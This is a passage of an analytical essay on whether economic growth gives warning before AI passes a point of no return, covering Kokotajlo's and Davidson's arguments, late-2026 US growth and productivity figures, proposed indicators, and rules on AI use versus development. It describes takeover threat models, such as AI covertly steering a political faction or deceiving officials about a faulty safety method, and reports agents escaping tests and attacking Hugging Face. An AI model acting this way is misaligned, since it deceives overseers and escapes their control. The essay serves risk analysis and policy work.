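Kokotajlo treats faster growth and the point of no return as separate effects of AI's capabilities. Each requires certain capabilities and then takes time to follow from them. Let G be the year when AI becomes able to accelerate growth and g the delay before it does so. Let P and p be the same for the point of no return. Growth then gives a warning of

(P + p) − (G + g) years.

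Suppose AI able to accelerate growth arrives in 2028, but companies need seven years to adopt it. AI able to take control arrives in 2031 and needs one year to do so. The warning is

(2031 + 1) − (2028 + 7) = −3 years,

so growth speeds up three years too late, even though the economically useful AI came first.

Kokotajlo gives several reasons why AI might take control more quickly than it could accelerate the whole economy. To accelerate the economy, AI has to be cheaper than the workers it replaces, and companies have to design products and build factories. A single AI that cost a million dollars a day could still be worth running if it directed a political faction from behind the scenes. It might only need to persuade officials that a faulty safety method had worked, so that they ignored the few people asking for more safeguards. AI without aims of its own could also cause trouble, for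 instance if its persuasion damaged public debate so badly that people could no longer agree on how to govern AI.

Kokotajlo's historical example is European conquest. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, yet world output was still on roughly its ancient trend, and its growth picked up only around 1850. The example shows that power can shift long before growth does. Kokotajlo accepts that it is a loose guide to AI, and people in 1700 could see the conquests without output statistics.

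He claims only that growth could come years before or after the point of no return, not that it always comes too late. In the comments on *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, another posting of the essay, he agreed that the GDP of the most advanced countries is a better measure than world GDP, because growth should accelerate there first. He thought most of his points still held.

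Even a prompt rise in growth takes time to detect. If growth varies by about one percentage point from year to year for other reasons, statisticians need roughly

(2 × 1 / d)² years

of data to be reasonably sure that AI has raised the average by d points. That is one year for a rise of two points, four years for one point and 16 years for half a point.

### Davidson's 15%

Davidson estimated a 15% chance that AI could disempower humanity before it adds $3 trillion a year to the world economy. One of his reasons was that AI might go from being able to add that much to being able to disempower humanity within a few years, while most of the economy was still slow to adopt it. AI companies might also prefer improving their models to selling them. He did not count AI's work on AI research towards the $3 trillion, so the sector that would adopt AI fastest would add nothing to the total.

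He had stronger reasons for thinking that AI would probably add $3 trillion a year to the economy before it could disempower humanity. He expected that by the time AI could disempower humanity, it would be able to do at least ten times as many cognitive tasks as the $3 trillion requires. People would be trying hard to profit from AI and to prevent a takeover. Developers would train AI for paid work rather than for seizing power, with military AI a possible exception. If the leading companies held back, others would specialise in selling AI. He also thought AGI was unlikely by 2030, when AI might already be adding $3 trillion a year.

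The point about training now looks weaker than the others. Customers pay for programming skill, so developers train for it, but the same skill helps an AI break into computers. The point about selling has held up well, since OpenAI and Anthropic both sell their models widely.

Even if the $3 trillion comes first, growth figures may give no clear warning. World output was about $100 trillion in 2022, so $3 trillion is around 3% of it. Spread over five years, it would add 0.6 percentage points a year to growth, and by the formula above statisticians would need about 11 years to be sure of a rise that small. AI companies' revenue would show the change much sooner, though it wouldn't reflect a model that a company kept for its own use.

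### US growth, productivity and pay in late 2026

The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, nearly twice the second-quarter rate, according to *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026). The government raised its initial estimate of 3.4% because of stronger consumer spending and business investment, including the construction of AI infrastructure.

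Much of this growth came from building AI rather than using it. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports from the first estimate that investment in computers and related equipment rose at an annual rate of 37.4%, and spending on software at 9.6%. Chip imports also surged, which reduced the effect on GDP. If a company spends $10 billion on a data centre, including $6 billion on imported chips, GDP rises by only $4 billion, whether or not the chips then do useful work.

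Output per hour is a better guide to what AI does for the firms that use it. It rose 2.1% over the year to the third quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That is close to the average of 2.22% since 1947 in Trading Economics' *United States Nonfarm Productivity QoQ*. Growth was 2.1% in 2025, down from 3.0% in 2024, according to the same page. The 2025 figure is well below Brynjolfsson's estimate of 2.7%, which weakens his case that the country had entered a "harvest phase".

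Productivity growth varies so much between quarters that a single quarter's figure can support almost any conclusion. Output per hour grew at an annual rate of 5.2% in the third quarter of 2025 but only 1.4% in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports that growth then rose to 3.6%, although it was just 0.3% in manufacturing. Statisticians calculated the 3.6% before the government raised its estimate of GDP, so they may revise it upwards.

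The fall in workers' share of income looks more dramatic, but it began long before AI could do much office work. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers' pay and benefits made up less than half of national income. *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) cites a different official measure, which fell from 63.9% in early 2000 to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, an average of about 0.42 points a year. The latest quarterly fall of 0.9 points equals about two years of decline at that rate, which is faster than usual but far short of AI Impacts' ten-year standard for a discontinuity.

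All three figures fit both the view that AI is spreading slowly, as earlier technologies did, and the view that its abilities are far ahead of its visible effects and that large effects could follow soon.

| Figure | If AI is spreading slowly | If capability is far ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of 4.3% | Companies are building data centres, but most firms still use AI lightly | Companies are building because they have seen what their newest models can do |
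| Output per hour up 2.1% in a year | AI has not lifted productivity above its usual rate | Firms have yet to reorganise, or are investing in changes that the statistics leave out |
| Workers' share at 49.6% | A decline that began decades ago has continued | AI has started to do work that employers used to pay people for |

Evidence separates two views only if one of them made it more likely. Suppose someone thinks the views equally probable, and would have given 2.1% productivity growth a 60% chance if AI were spreading slowly and a 50% chance if capability were far ahead. After seeing the figure, the chance they give to the second view should fall only from 50% to

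0.5 / (0.5 + 0.6) ≈ 45%.

None of these statistics would have revealed the break-in at Hugging Face either, though it happened in the same quarter. People learned of it from the companies involved and from outside investigators.

### Indicators that would separate the two views

Better indicators measure how much AI does on its own and how quickly a new model changes a sector.

| Indicator | Sign that AI is spreading slowly | Sign that a rapid change is close | What people collect now |
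|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of unsupervised AI work | Most of it stays in software and AI companies | It grows quickly in ordinary firms | OpenAI has published figures for its own researchers; workplace surveys mostly ask about people's time |
| Firms run mainly by AI | They remain rare | They take customers from older firms within a few years | The Census Bureau counts firms that use AI, which is a much wider group |
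| Time from a model's release to a measurable change in a sector | It remains several years in most sectors | It falls to months outside software and mathematics | Researchers can work it out for some sectors from existing records |
| Share of AI research that AI does | People still steer most of the work | AI does most of it unaided | Companies publish figures based on different definitions |

Bengio and colleagues provide a baseline for the time from release to impact. Programming assistants were widely used within one to four years of release. Medical AI that matched human diagnosis in research settings often needed another three to five years for approval, training and integration into clinics. If the next such system spread through hospitals within a year, that would be much stronger evidence of fast impact than one quarter of strong GDP growth. However, this measure starts at public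 release, so it misses the more capable systems that AI companies have in-house.

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND study, propose two triggers that should make governments reconsider any plan that assumes AGI is far off. One is AI that can complete software projects of several weeks on its own. If that means two 40-hour weeks, the best public models, with horizons of up to 27 hours, need another

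log₂(80 / 27) ≈ 1.6 doublings.

At METR's latest pace of 3.6 months per doubling, this would take about six months. A government that wanted a success rate above 50% would have to wait longer.

The other trigger is AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Whether this has already happened depends on the definition. Claude writes most of Anthropic's new code, for example, but people are still involved in most code changes at Google. Sarma and colleagues want AI companies to develop standard measures. They expect individual companies to hesitate, because publishing the figures could help competitors or draw regulators' attention. They suggest that the companies act together or that governments arrange an agreement.

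Narayanan and Kapoor also want better measurement. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they describe plans to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares AI agents, into an early-warning system that would identify when agents became capable enough to transform a particular domain. They consider that level of capability necessary but not always sufficient for a transformation, so people could use a warning to decide where to look for impact, but not as evidence that it had begun.

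### Rules on use and rules on development

Narayanan and Kapoor would direct policy mainly at how people use AI. They think AI's social effects are hard to foresee, so they favour resilient institutions that can adapt quickly to surprises, instead of relying on predictions or trying to prevent every harm. They apply this to possible catastrophes as well as everyday problems.

Resilience has the advantage of working whoever or whatever causes the damage. A hospital that can operate for a week without its computers is safer from criminals, software faults and rogue AI alike. In the earlier example of an attack that cut output by 47%, a two-week interruption cost about 1.8% of a year's output. If backups shortened it to three days, the cost would fall to

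0.47 × 3 / 365 ≈ 0.4%.

But resilience helps only if people can recover afterwards. Kokotajlo's point of no return is, by definition, a point after which they mostly cannot.

Rules on use also come too late if a model causes harm before anyone outside its developer has access to it, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did. To cover such cases, governments would need to regulate development and companies' internal use of their models, for example how securely they isolate test systems, how closely they monitor their agents and what they must report.

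Such rules could protect many sectors at once. Bengio and colleagues point out that a small number of models underlie products in health care, finance and education, and a fault in one can spread to everything built on it. But a regulator who steps in before a model has any users has to judge possible harms from tests, which predict real behaviour poorly. The regulator may therefore hold back work that would have harmed nobody. Rules for developers also do little about models already in circulation, like the cheap open ones that attackers used in autumn 2026, so the organisations that attackers target have to protect themselves against these.

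The case for each kind of rule therefore depends on how harm is likely to arise. An AI that makes biased claims decisions harms customers only if insurers use it, so an insurance regulator is well placed to deal with the problem. An agent that escapes from a test can cause harm even if no customer ever uses it, and only the developer can stop it at the start.

### What the two camps agreed

*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), a joint statement from both camps, sets out their shared views. Both accept that AI will behave like a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, meaning AI that can do virtually everything top humans can, but faster and more cheaply. They also agree that if companies developed and deployed strong AGI within the next decade, the result would not be normal at all. Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect this,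 because they think building it would require slow feedback from the real world. The three forecasters from the *AI 2027* camp gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for strong AGI.

The statement grew out of a workshop in July 2025, where members of both camps spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none. They all expected people to still do most jobs in early 2029. This makes the dispute hard to settle with evidence, since both camps predicted an ordinary-looking economy in 2028. They were working together on measures that might distinguish their two futures sooner.

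Their agreement on policy goes further than their forecasts might suggest:

- Developers should have to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors should evaluate systems during and after training, and whistleblowers need stronger protection.
- Governments should build up the expertise to follow both AI's capabilities and its diffusion.
- Nobody should give current AI systems autonomous control of critical systems, such as nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions.
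- The spread of AI through the economy is generally good, partly because it teaches people about AI's weaknesses and can strengthen their defences.
- A secret intelligence explosion, or anything similar, would be dangerous, and governments should watch for one.

The last point matters most for the dispute over where rules should apply. If rapid progress in secret is dangerous, governments need information about models that nobody has deployed. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept this and still oppose wider controls on development, since a duty to disclose doesn't stop a company from training a model. But it does extend policy to models that haven't reached deployment, the stage at which they say risks arise.

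The camps still disagree about what to do with the information. Both call alignment unsolved and want safeguards that work without it. *AI 2027* expects those safeguards to fail as AI becomes superhuman, so on that view a report of rapid internal progress could be a reason to stop. Narayanan and Kapoor have more confidence in controls such as restricted access and human approval, and could see the same report as a reason to tighten them.

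### Acting before the pace is clear

Bengio and colleagues warn that rules designed for rapid deployment may be premature and that rules assuming slow adoption may be too weak. Acting before the evidence is firm can entrench a measure that does not work, but waiting for that evidence can leave people exposed to harm.

The two mistakes need not cost the same. Suppose a rule on internal testing costs companies $10 billion a year and would prevent $500 billion of harm in any year in which a model escaped. The rule is worth having if the yearly chance of an escape is above

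10 / 500 = 2%.

A government could then support the rule even if it thought an escape very unlikely. The calculation assumes that the rule works, so Bengio and colleagues' warning about entrenching bad measures matters here. If the rule prevented only a tenth of the harm, the chance of an escape would have to be 20% to justify the same cost.

Sarma and colleagues suggest basing each policy on the evidence most relevant to it. Safety and security measures should respond to what AI can do and to whether that changes an existing danger, for example by shifting the balance between hackers and defenders. Policies for workers can respond to changes in jobs and productivity. On this view, labour's share of income is a reasonable guide to whether workers need more support, but not to whether a developer's test systems are secure.

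Some economists would act before the statistics arrive, even on jobs. *We Must Act Now* (2026), a notice from the Stone Center at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reports that hundreds of economists and technology leaders signed a statement in July 2026 calling on policymakers to act now to steer AI towards complementing people.

Governments risk acting too slowly whichever evidence they use, because major laws usually take years to pass and AI improves from month to month. If time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would grow about a hundredfold in the two years a legislature spent on a bill. A law could allow for this by setting its triggers in advance. For example, a duty to report on internal models could begin as soon as AI passed an agreed test.
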